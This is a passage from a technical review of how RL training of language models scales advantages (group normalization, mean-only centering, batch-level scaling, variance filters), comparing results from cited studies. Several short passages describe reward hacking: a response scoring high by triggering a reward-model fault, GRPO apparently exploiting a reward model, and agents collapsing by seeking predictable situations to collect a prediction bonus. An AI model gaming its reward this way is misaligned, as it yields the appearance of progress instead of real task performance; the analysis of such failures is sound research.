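Adam cancels most of the effect of the scores' scale on the size of the updates, but it doesn't correct the balance between the scores and the KL penalty. To keep that balance on a typical prompt after removing the division, a team has to multiply the KL weight by the typical within-group standard deviation. If that is 2.5, a weight of 0.04 has to rise to 0.1. If the weight stays at 0.04, the penalty is 2.5 times weaker relative to the scores, and the policy can move further from the text on which the reward model is accurate. With scores between 0 and 1, an unchanged KL weight makes the penalty stronger relative to the scores, five times as strong if the typical standard deviation is 0.2.

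The balance between the scores and the KL penalty also shifts during a run. If the responses to each prompt grow more alike and the spread of their scores halves, the KL penalty counts twice as much relative to the scores. That is often reasonable, since smaller score differences are a weaker reason to move away from the reference model.

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which limits how much mean-only centering protects against noise. A single batch of near-tied groups produces a small step because the average still reflects the larger gradients of earlier batches. If most groups gradually become near-tied, the average falls too, and the steps return to roughly their former size. The average covers about the last 50 steps with the Adam settings that Weng and colleagues used. Mean-only centering therefore keeps near-tied prompts from outweighing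 informative ones in the same stretch of training. If almost every prompt in a run is near-tied, it offers little protection beyond making the KL penalty increasingly strong relative to the reward signal.

### One outlying score

Group normalization caps advantages at $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ responses, which is 2.65 for groups of eight. Mean-only centering does not impose this cap.

Suppose a batch contains 32 groups of eight responses, and the scores in 31 of the groups have a standard deviation of 1. In the remaining group, seven responses score 0 and the eighth scores 20 because it triggers a fault in the reward model.

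| | Group normalization | Mean-only centering |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the outlier | 2.65 | 17.5 |
| Advantage of the other seven | −0.38 | −2.5 |
| Group's share of the batch's squared advantage | 3% | 59% |

With mean-only centering, one faulty score outweighs the other 31 prompts together. Gradient clipping doesn't fix this because it limits the length of the whole batch's gradient, which shrinks the useful contributions too. The clip in the GRPO objective doesn't help either, since it limits changes in probability, not the advantage.

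Even if the outlier is a much better response, the size of its advantage is hard to justify. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5 means people would prefer the higher-scoring response in 99.3% of comparisons. Increasing the gap to 20 adds less than one percentage point to that rate but makes the advantage four times as large. Before removing the division, a team should therefore check the largest centered scores in its logs as well as the smallest spreads.

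### A test with reward model scores

Li and colleagues at Meta, who also proposed the noise model that splits a score into quality and error, ran the closest published test. Their method, DARLING, rewards responses for being both good and different from one another. To choose its advantage formula, they trained models with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored its responses. Training used 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled eight responses to each. The runs averaged the loss over all tokens in a group and did not divide by each response's length. This comparison isolates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, whereas the Dr. GRPO experiments removed both divisors together.

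It covered three rewards. The first was the reward model score alone. The second multiplied the score by the share of a response's four-word phrases that appeared in no other response in the group. The third, DARLING's own reward, multiplied the score by the fraction of the other responses that a small classifier judged different in meaning.

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | AlpacaEval wins | Arena-Hard creative writing wins | Distinct answers |
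|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Score | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Score | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Score × new phrases | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Score × new phrases | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Score × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Score × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often GPT-4o, acting as the judge, prefers the model's response to a fixed comparison response. Both figures are adjusted for length. The last column comes from NoveltyBench, which counts how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

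With the plain score, removing the division raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 3.8 percentage points and the Arena-Hard creative writing win rate by 7.0. The AlpacaEval gain was 4.2 points before the length adjustment, so longer responses don't seem to explain it. The Arena-Hard error ranges, 57.6 to 65.6 with the division and 64.6 to 70.8 without it, barely overlap.

The only result that got worse was Arena-Hard for DARLING's own reward, which fell from 69.7% to 68.8%, well within the margin of error of three to four points. Between the same two runs, AlpacaEval wins rose by 3.5 points, and the number of distinct answers rose from 3.35 to 5.49.

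With the plain score, training reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08 with the division and to 2.28 without it, so removing the division prevented only about 6% of the loss in diversity. The much larger recovery in the last row required a reward for diversity.

The runs with the plain score are also the cleanest test, because subtracting the mean cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. In the runs that multiply the score by diversity, the constant does not cancel. A larger constant makes diversity add more to the score on that prompt, so the spread within a group depends partly on the constant.

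Li and colleagues argue that subtracting only the mean helps because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise in dense rewards. The results fit that explanation, but the comparison doesn't measure the noise in Athene-RM-8B's scores or count the groups whose scores are nearly tied. It also leaves out Arena-Hard's mathematics and coding prompts, so the evidence for better quality comes from general instructions and creative writing.

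### Other explanations for the gain

Removing the division changes the relative weights of the prompts, and it can also change the overall size of the advantages. The paper lists one learning rate, 0.000001, and one KL weight, 0.001, for all the runs on WildChat. If Athene-RM-8B's typical within-group standard deviation was far from 1, the runs without the division also had larger or smaller advantages overall, and they may have done better partly because the new size happened to suit the learning rate. Only runs with matched step sizes could rule out this explanation. The balance between the advantages and the KL penalty would also have shifted, although the penalty was probably weak in both cases because its weight was so low.

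The result could also be due to chance, since the paper reports training one model per method. The margins of error on Arena-Hard cover the evaluation, not how much the result would change if the training were repeated. AlpacaEval wins rose in all three pairs of runs, by between 3.5 and 5.3 points, but this is only slight evidence against chance, because three rises in a row would still happen one time in eight if the division made no difference. The table's other columns add less evidence than they seem to, because they evaluate the same six trained models.

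In the mathematics runs, by contrast, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems with 0/1 rewards and groups of eight. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right was 53.4% in both cases. Without the division, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 21.2% on AIME 2025 and fell from 42.3% to 41.4% on OlympiadBench.

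Under 0/1 rewards, advantages are at most half as large without the division as with it. The unchanged accuracy suggests that a change in overall size need not matter much. But these runs had no KL penalty, so they don't test the effect of shrinking the advantages relative to that penalty.

Li and colleagues attribute the null result to rewards that contain no noise. A simpler explanation is that, with 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups that contain both 0s and 1s, so removing it barely changes the relative weight of the prompts. Both explanations fit the result, and separating them would require a noise-free reward whose spread varies widely between groups, or a noisy reward whose spread varies little.

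### A test with rubric scores

Weng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their checklist-based reward between 0 and 1. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies the clip to the whole response at once. One version divided by the group's standard deviation. The other multiplied the centered rewards by a fixed 6:

$$A_i = 6\,\big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

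The multiplier keeps the advantages close to their usual size. It gives the same advantages as dividing by the group's standard deviation when that standard deviation is 1/6, or about 0.17. Weng and colleagues compare a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the best response an advantage of 1.22 in both groups, while the fixed multiplier gives it 3 in the first and 0.3 in the second.

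The two versions behaved alike early in training. Later, the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and in validation reward on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. This timing is consistent with scores within a group becoming nearly tied as the policy improves, though the paper doesn't report their spread.

This test is better controlled than the one at Meta because the multiplier roughly matched the overall size of the advantages. The match is only partial, since a standard deviation of 1/6 may not have been typical throughout the run.

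Weng and colleagues call the comparison a diagnostic, not a main result. It used a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, than their main experiments, and they show the results only as smoothed curves, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap is random fluctuation. Their main runs all left out the division and improved four different models. This shows that subtracting only the mean works with this kind of reward, but not that it works better than also dividing, because there were no matching runs that kept the division.

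A fixed multiplier can also easily distort a comparison between rewards. In another experiment in the same paper, Weng and colleagues trained the 7B model once with their own reward and once with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, keeping the optimization settings the same. The average over three benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 49.9 with their reward and to 44.2 with the reward model. Under group normalization, the scale of the scores would not matter. With mean-only centering, raw reward model scores multiplied by 6 could give far larger advantages than a reward that stays between 0 and 1. Unless the scores are first put on a common scale, such a comparison also tests two different balances between the reward and the KL penalty.

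### Forecasts that become too confident

Experiments on forecasting show another way that dividing by the standard deviation can harm training with noisy rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, a model states the probability of an uncertain event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability. All the responses in a group forecast the same event, so they share one random outcome.

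Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and four responses forecast 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.15. If it doesn't, the most confident forecasts get much lower rewards, and the standard deviation is 0.52. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore reduces the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward for being right. The table gives each forecast's advantage, averaged over both outcomes.

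| Forecast | Mean-only centering | Group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | −0.64 |
| 70% | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 90% | −0.10 | 0.44 |

Mean-only centering favors the correct forecast of 70%. Group normalization discourages it and favors 90% instead.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the forecast that the division rewards. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. In very large groups, and ignoring $\epsilon$, the policy moves as if the true probabilities were

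$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

For the four forecasts above, this gives 89% instead of 70%. The target also moves as the policy changes. If all the forecasts lie close to some value $m$, the formula for an event with two outcomes simplifies to

$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}$$

A policy that already forecasts the correct 70% gets a target of 84%. Once it forecasts 84%, the target rises to 93%, and it keeps rising toward 100%. For events less likely than 50%, the target moves toward zero in the same way.

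The experimental results in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* match this calculation. In a simulation with 20 categories of events, GRPO converged to the highest available forecast, 99%, for categories where the event's probability was above 50%, and to the lowest, 1%, for those where it was below. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* also trained Qwen3-4B on laboratory results to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event occurred.

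| Task | Scaling | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Group normalization | 0.239 | 75% |
| Simulation | Mean-only centering | 0.002 | 75% |
| Gene experiments | Group normalization | 0.292 | 67% |
| Gene experiments | Mean-only centering | 0.036 | 68% |

Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. A team that tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

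A difference in step size can't explain the simulation result, because a smaller step would have taken the policy to the same extreme forecasts more slowly. The size of the effect in the gene experiments is less certain. The authors evaluated mean-only centering at the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They used the same checkpoint for GRPO, although its validation reward had begun to fall early in training, because they wanted to see which forecasts GRPO would converge to. Stopping at GRPO's best checkpoint might have reduced the overconfidence.

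Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model with 106 billion parameters. Their agent searches an archive of dated news articles and then forecasts events taken from the prediction market Polymarket. They trained it with and without the division under two rewards, the logarithmic score and the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of each probability. The division made the forecasts progressively worse under both rewards, even when measured by the score not used in training. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the forecasts got worse mostly because they were too extreme.

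The differences at the final checkpoint were statistically significant, but the intervals reflect only the choice of test events, not variation between training runs. The formula above also assumes that all forecasts in a group use the same evidence, whereas these agents search separately and may find different articles. Ye and colleagues point out that the division does not always cause overconfidence. With more than two outcomes, it can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

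This mechanism requires a random event that affects a whole group. An ordinary reward model doesn't produce one because it gives the same response the same score each time, but a grader that draws one random reference answer or set of criteria for each group could. If some draws spread the scores out and others compress them, dividing by the standard deviation gives the compressed groups more weight than they would otherwise have, while subtracting only the mean preserves the average over the draws.

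### A bonus that takes over failed attempts

Small additional rewards can become a problem when the main reward is tied. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies this in language-model agents trained with GRPO and given a dense reward for correctly predicting their next observation. Training collapsed because the agents could earn this reward by staying in predictable situations, whether or not they made progress on the task.

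When every attempt in a group fails, all of them get the same task reward, so the prediction reward alone determines their advantages. Suppose success is worth 1, and four failed attempts receive prediction rewards of 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Group normalization gives the most predictable failure an advantage of 1.26. In a group with two successes and two failures, ignoring the prediction reward, each success gets only 1. If we subtract only the mean, the most predictable failure gets 0.02 and each success gets 0.5.

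Groups with no successful attempts are common when a task is hard. If 5% of attempts succeed, about 81% of groups of four have no success. Under group normalization, these groups account for about 81% of the total squared advantage, all of it from the prediction bonus. With mean-only centering and bonuses of this size, they account for about 0.6%.

Removing the division would not always make the bonus harmless. If a long stretch of training contains no successes, the bonus is the only reward signal left, and Adam will scale its small gradients back up. The paper also notes that a prediction reward worked for another method, RWML, on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. RWML based its reward on how close the predicted and actual observations were in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

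A learned reward model can create the same situation without any bonus, because it may give slightly different scores to equally wrong responses.

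## Scaling by the whole batch

With mean-only centering, the size of the advantages depends on the units of the reward model's scores. Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same standard deviation removes that dependence without changing the relative weights of the prompts. Researchers call this batch normalization or global normalization, but each name can refer to either of two procedures. Batch-level scaling subtracts each group's mean and then divides by one standard deviation for the batch. Whole-batch normalization subtracts the mean of the entire batch instead, which makes a large difference with reward model scores.

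### One divisor for all groups

Batch-level scaling gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\text{group})}{\sigma_B}$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the centered scores over the whole batch. If all groups have the same size, $\sigma_B^2$ is the average of the group variances.

Suppose a batch consists of two groups, one with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the other with scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. Their variances are 1.25 and 0.0005, which average 0.625, so $\sigma_B$ is 0.79. The best response gets an advantage of 1.90 in the first group and 0.04 in the second. Batch-level scaling preserves the fifty-fold difference between the groups, whereas group normalization would give the best response in each group an advantage of 1.34. It also keeps the same balance of signal and noise as mean-only centering.

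If someone triples all the scores, $\sigma_B$ triples too and the advantages stay the same, so the KL weight doesn't need retuning. A run that mixes a reward model with a 0-to-1 grader still needs a separate $\sigma_B$ for each, or the source whose scores vary more will dominate the update.

The standard deviation also depends on whether the program computes it from the centered scores or the raw ones. Raw scores differ between prompts as well as within them, partly because a reward model trained on pairs can add an arbitrary constant to each prompt's scores. If the reward model scored the second group 3 points higher, the raw standard deviation of the eight scores would be 1.70. Every advantage would then be less than half as large, although the differences within each group had not changed.

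### Subtracting the mean of the batch

The same 3-point shift does more damage under whole-batch normalization because the batch mean is now 2, the score of the best response in the first group.

| Score | Batch-level scaling | Whole-batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.59 |
| 0 | −0.63 | −1.18 |
| −1 | −1.90 | −1.77 |
| 3.53 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 3.51 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
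| 3.49 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| 3.47 | −0.04 | 0.87 |

Training now reinforces all four of the nearly tied responses but not the best response to the other prompt. But the 3 points may be only that prompt's arbitrary constant.

Over many samples, the harm is smaller than it looks in the table. A constant shared by all responses to a prompt acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected update, so apart from the size of the divisor, the two procedures push the policy in the same direction on average. But the constant does add variance. It makes up more than 99.9% of the close group's squared advantage, so in any single update this group mostly raises the probability of whichever four responses the policy happened to write. Once the clip takes effect, the constant also no longer cancels exactly, because the clip treats positive and negative advantages differently.

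*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has two versions. The plain version normalizes scores over the whole batch, which works even with one response per prompt, where no group mean exists. The version "with baseline" first subtracts the group mean, then normalizes the centered scores over the batch. With equal group sizes, the centered scores already average zero, so normalizing only divides them by the batch standard deviation. A run described as using REINFORCE++ may therefore have subtracted either the batch mean or the group mean.

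The versions also treat the KL penalty differently. The variant adds it to the loss as a separate term, so dividing by the batch standard deviation keeps the scores on a consistent scale relative to the penalty. The plain version subtracts the penalty from each score before normalizing. The division then scales both equally, so the right KL weight still depends on the reward model's units.

### A retrieval model that hardly learned

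The best evidence of how using the wrong mean can affect training comes from a search task. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to add helpful words to both search queries and documents. The reward was NDCG, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a ranking puts the relevant documents first. NDCG is graded rather than right-or-wrong, and a formula computes it from known relevant documents, so it isn't a learned score.

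The reward still contained a little noise. The ranking depends on which version of each document the search uses, and trying every combination would take too long, so the program averaged over random combinations. This left a sampling variance of about 0.00001, or a standard deviation of about 0.003. When all versions of a text were equally good, group normalization scaled this noise up to a standard deviation of 1.

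Whole-batch normalization avoided that problem, but some queries are much harder than others, and the differences between queries swamped those between versions of the same query. All versions of an easy query tended to get positive advantages, and all versions of a hard one negative advantages.

The untrained model scored 0.363 on a medical collection with keyword search and 0.371 with a search based on text embeddings. Training with whole-batch normalization raised the keyword score by at most 0.003 and lowered the embedding score by about 0.02. The retrieval study's recommended method, which subtracts the group mean without dividing, scored 0.403 with keyword search and 0.384 with embedding search.

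That method also multiplied the advantages of queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents by different constants, and it performed poorly without them, so its lead doesn't come from the choice of mean alone. The study didn't try the group mean with a batch standard deviation, so its failed run isn't evidence against batch-level scaling. With a reward model, the differences between prompts include arbitrary constants as well as real difficulty, so whole-batch normalization has at least as many ways to fail.

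### When other prompts set the scale

Even when the group mean is subtracted from each reward, dividing by a standard deviation shared across the batch makes each group's advantages depend on the other groups. Group normalization fixes the sum of squared advantages within each group, while batch-level scaling fixes only the total across the batch, so each group's share can vary. That total equals the number of responses in the batch.

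One outlying group can account for most of the batch's total squared advantage. In the earlier batch of 32 groups, 31 had a standard deviation of 1, and the last had seven scores of 0 and one of 20. The last group raises $\sigma_B$ from 1 to 1.53, which shrinks the advantages in the other 31 groups by about a third. The score of 20 gets an advantage of 11.4, compared with 2.65 under group normalization, and its group accounts for 59% of the total. No advantage in a batch of this size can exceed 15, but that limit is too high to offer much protection.

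The scale also changes from batch to batch. The best of the four nearly tied responses gets an advantage of 0.04 when its group shares a batch with the wide group. In a batch containing only groups like its own, it would get 1.34, about 35 times as much. The division would then enlarge noise just as group normalization does.

A whole run can drift toward that state as the policy's responses become more alike. Batch-level scaling keeps the advantages at full size, so the KL penalty doesn't become stronger relative to them, as it does under mean-only centering.

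The divisor jumps more between batches when batches are small. Suppose half of all prompts produce groups like the wide one and half produce groups like the close one. In a batch of four groups, all four are close ones 6% of the time, and the divisor falls from its typical 0.79 to 0.022. With 32 groups this practically never happens, and the standard error of the batch's standard deviation is about 9%, falling to about 4% with 128 groups. The number of groups matters more than the number of responses, because eight responses to one prompt give only one sample of how widely a prompt's scores can spread.

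Averaging $\sigma_B^2$ over many recent batches smooths out the jumps but still follows the slow drift. Measuring the standard deviation once before training and keeping it fixed removes both. This is equivalent to mean-only centering with a constant multiplier, like the factor of 6 that Weng and colleagues used.

### Comparisons on problems a program can check

Most published comparisons use verifier rewards, where the choice of divisor changes the relative weight of prompts least. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*. They trained the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. All runs subtracted the group mean, then divided by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch.

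*Tricks or Traps?* reports that dividing by the batch's standard deviation clearly improved accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks. The paper shows the results only as smoothed curves, and the published configuration lists a single random seed, so the size and reliability of the gain are hard to judge.

The paper's explanation is that dividing by the batch standard deviation makes the gradients smaller. But if the program computes that standard deviation from centered scores, the gradients should be larger than under group normalization. Suppose that in half the groups in a batch, the responses are all right or all wrong. Those groups have zero advantages under either method. Group normalization then gives the batch half the usual total squared advantage. Batch-level scaling gives the full total to the remaining groups, so their advantages are about 1.4 times as large on average. The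 explanation could hold if the program used raw scores, which have a larger standard deviation, but the paper describes the combination only in words, so it is unclear which scores were used.

In another experiment, the same researchers removed the standard deviation from batch normalization. This made training more stable and more accurate on easy problems, where the policy soon answered almost everything alike and rewards barely varied. It made little difference on hard problems, where rewards continued to vary widely. The text says the experiment used the batch mean, but the formula subtracts the group mean. Either way, the result suggests that a batch divisor can shrink too far during a run, even with right-or-wrong rewards.

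*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on training its first reasoning models, compared dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation, dividing by the group's, and not dividing at all on mathematics and programming problems. The three methods did not differ significantly in benchmark results or in how fast responses grew longer, but Mistral still chose to divide by the batch's standard deviation.

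Its rewards came from programs but could take values other than 0 and 1. A response earned 0.1 for the right format, another 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for keeping to the user's language, with a penalty of up to 0.1 for excessive length. Rewards within a group could therefore differ by small amounts, as in the Countdown experiments, where the division lowered the smaller model's score by 25 points. The outcome may have been different here because Mistral started from models that already followed instructions well, so fewer groups may have had responses that differed only in format. The report doesn't give the number of such groups, and it shows this comparison only as curves, without the size of the model or the number of runs.

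*Magistral* also reports less stable training with batches of 1,024 responses or fewer, which it links to outdated responses. The system generated 4,096 responses at a time, so with small batches the policy had changed several times before training used them. The instability is therefore weak evidence that small batches estimate the scale badly.

The comparisons in *REINFORCE++* mostly favor a batch divisor. The table gives scores on each test, with the mean that the REINFORCE++ run subtracted.

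| Test | Reward in training | Mean subtracted | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, average | Verifier | Batch | 62.1 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2024 competition | Verifier | Batch | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| AMC 2023 competition | Verifier | Batch | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| MATH-500 | Verifier | Batch | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools | Verifier | Group | 24.1 | 22.6 |
| Chat, Arena-Hard | Reward model | Batch | 46.7 | 46.8 |

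Only the row for mathematics with Python tools tests batch-level scaling, and the method in that row also used a different estimate of the KL penalty. The 1.5-point gain could come from either change.

The largest contrast comes from training on 30 competition problems from AIME 2024. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but solved none from AIME 2025 on the first attempt and 0.4% within 16 attempts. REINFORCE++, with the batch mean, reached 71% on the training problems and solved 2.5% of AIME 2025 on the first attempt and 40% within 16. A run on 30 problems is an extreme test of memorization, and REINFORCE++ learned more slowly and had learned less of the training set by the end. Comparing the two at equal training accuracy would show whether the divisor improves generalization or only delays overfitting.

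The advantages do not shrink as a group's standard deviation approaches zero, but Hu and colleagues overstate this when they explain such failures by saying that the advantages explode.

*REINFORCE++* cites three outside studies in support, though one of them, *Tricks or Traps?*, shares an author with it, Jian Hu. ScaleRL, a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, compared ways of estimating advantages in experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours. According to *REINFORCE++*, it found batch-level normalization slightly better than GRPO's division in compute efficiency and final performance. This summary doesn't specify whether ScaleRL subtracted the group mean or the batch mean. DLER found that when training cut responses off at a length limit, accuracy declined under group normalization, while batch-level normalization stayed stable. Both ScaleRL and DLER concern reasoning models, so they add little about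 learned reward models.

In the recommender study, which also used no learned reward model, batch-level scaling fixed a run that had diverged, but per-group scaling did better in some other runs.

### The test with a reward model

Of these comparisons, only the one in the table's chat row used a learned reward model. Hu and colleagues trained the reward model on about 700,000 human preference pairs, then used it to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts. REINFORCE++ and GRPO tied on the benchmark, and their responses averaged 832 and 860 tokens, respectively.

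GRPO's reward and its divergence from the reference model both rose faster at first. The researchers take this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model. The two methods tied on the benchmark, which gives that interpretation little support, although a longer run might have separated them.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the divisor, because the two methods differed in other ways. REINFORCE++ sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO sampled four. REINFORCE++ also subtracted the batch mean, and the two methods applied the KL penalty differently. Matching GRPO with a single response per prompt is a good result for efficiency, but harm from subtracting the batch mean could have canceled out a benefit from dividing by the batch standard deviation.

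The same experiment included RLOO, which doesn't divide by a standard deviation. With four responses per prompt, it scored 44.6, two points below GRPO. This conflicts with Meta's results, where removing the division helped. The paper gives no error ranges for these scores, and GRPO and RLOO differ in more than the division, so the gap is weak evidence for dividing.

None of these studies compares batch-level scaling with group normalization under a learned reward model with everything else equal. The closest evidence is Meta's comparison of mean-only centering with group normalization, because batch-level scaling gives the prompts in a batch the same relative weights as mean-only centering. These studies therefore support a similar gain from batch-level scaling only by inference.

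### A convergence argument for the batch divisor

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer a batch divisor. Its method for training agents that act over several turns subtracts the group mean, then divides by the batch standard deviation. The argument uses Mirror Learning, a framework for proving that a policy improves with every update. Each update maximizes the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The proof requires that this penalty is never negative and has zero gradient at the old policy.

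GRPO's clipped objective implies such a cost. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of a response by $\rho$, that the response has a centered reward of $A$, and that the group's standard deviation is $\delta$. As long as $\rho$ stays inside the clipping range, the response contributes

$$\rho A - \frac{\rho A}{\delta} = \rho A\left(1 - \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

This quantity is negative when $A$ is positive and $\delta < 1$, or when $A$ is negative and $\delta > 1$. Only $\delta = 1$ avoids both cases, so *SeeUPO* concludes that group normalization breaks the guarantee. According to the paper, batch-level scaling preserves the guarantee because dividing the whole objective by one positive constant doesn't change which policy maximizes it.

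The paper judges the two divisors by different standards. A batch divisor of 2 would fail the cost condition just as a group's $\delta$ of 2 would. The paper exempts the batch divisor because a constant factor doesn't move the maximum, but $\delta$ is also a constant factor for any single prompt. If the policy could change its responses to each prompt independently, group normalization wouldn't move any maximum either. The divisors lead to different policies only when prompts share the policy's parameters and improving the responses to one prompt worsens the responses to another. The argument is therefore about how much weight each prompt should get, and it doesn't show that group normalization prevents convergence in general.

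The exemption doesn't cover whole-batch normalization of raw scores, since subtracting a nonzero batch mean can change the sign of an advantage and therefore how the clip affects it. It also doesn't hold when there is a separate KL penalty, because the divisor then changes the size of the advantages relative to the penalty. *SeeUPO*'s own runs used such a penalty, with a small weight of 0.002.

Those runs trained Qwen3-14B on two benchmarks, with eight attempts at each task. In AppWorld, an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps, and BFCL v4 tests function calls over several turns. Programs checked the results, so the rewards came from verifiers. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts.

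| Scaling | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-only centering | 39.9% | 54.3% |
| Group normalization | 62.4% | 58.2% |
| Batch-level scaling | 63.6% | 58.0% |

Batch-level scaling and group normalization scored within 1.3 points of each other on both benchmarks, although only batch-level scaling has the claimed guarantee. Mean-only centering, which also has the guarantee, scored more than 20 points lower on AppWorld. If each update reached the maximum of its objective, mean-only centering and batch-level scaling would have produced nearly the same policy. Actual training takes only a few gradient steps per batch, so the size of the advantages can also matter. The paper attributes the gap to numerical stability but doesn't test that explanation, for example by multiplying the centered rewards by a constant. It also reports only one figure per method, so some of the gap may be due to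 chance.

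## Filtering, damping or ranking near-tied groups

Mean-only centering and batch-level scaling reduce the weight of near-tied groups, but they also change the balance among the other groups. A team can instead change only the near-tied groups, by filtering them out of the update or damping their advantages. Another proposal replaces scores with ranks, which limits the effect of outliers but does not reduce the noise in near-tied groups.

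### A threshold for the spread

DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, drops every group in which all responses received the same reward. With 0/1 rewards, these are the groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. Their advantages are zero, so dropping these groups loses no reward signal and removes only terms such as the KL penalty, which apply regardless of reward.

Reward model scores almost never tie exactly, so DAPO's rule would keep the group with scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. A filter for such scores needs a threshold above zero. A reasonable first choice is the score noise $\tau$, which a team can estimate by comparing two reward models. Any threshold leads to two kinds of mistake, which the table shows for groups of eight with normally distributed quality and noise.

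| Filter drops groups with a standard deviation below | Groups of equally good responses that it keeps | Groups with half their variance from quality that it drops |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 33% | 22% |
| $1.33\,\tau$ | 5% | 58% |

A group that passes the filter keeps its full advantages, so with the lower threshold, a third of the groups that contain only noise still affect the policy as much as they would without the filter.

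*RAGEN-2* avoids the noise estimate by using a relative threshold. Its filter ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. In the earlier log of eight groups, the three widest account for 94% of the variance, so the filter keeps those and drops the other five, including one whose standard deviation of 0.25 is above the noise of 0.2. A share of 95% would keep that group too and drop only the four near-tied ones.

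A relative threshold can't detect that every group in a batch is near-tied. If all eight groups have the same tiny variance, the filter keeps all eight. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the filter always keeps at least the prompt with the highest variance, although they write that it can reject entire batches.

### How the variance filter performed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four tasks: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake (navigation on a slippery grid), mathematics questions, and Countdown. Each batch contained 8 prompts with 16 attempts each. The rewards came from the tasks themselves, not from a learned reward model. The table gives peak success rates averaged over the four tasks.

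| Method | Without the filter | Change with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | +6.9 points |
| DAPO | 67.4% | +2.9 |
| GRPO | 67.5% | +2.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.8% | +0.8 |

The paper's own table gives GRPO an average gain of 3.7 points, but the changes it lists for the four tasks average 2.4.

The filter helped Dr. GRPO least, which makes sense because low-variance prompts already have little weight when advantages are only centered. But it helped PPO most, and PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so the filter must do more than undo that division. Wang and colleagues point to the KL penalty and entropy bonus, which act equally strongly on every prompt. On low-variance prompts, these terms dominate the update, and the model's reasoning gradually depends less on the prompt. Filtering out these prompts removes both the noise and the two terms' effect on them.

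Dr. GRPO's low average comes mainly from FrozenLake, where it scored 23.2% and GRPO scored 70.9%. The researchers did not test whether a larger step size would close this gap.

On Sokoban, the researchers also sorted the prompts by variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, compared with 12.9% for training on all the prompts.

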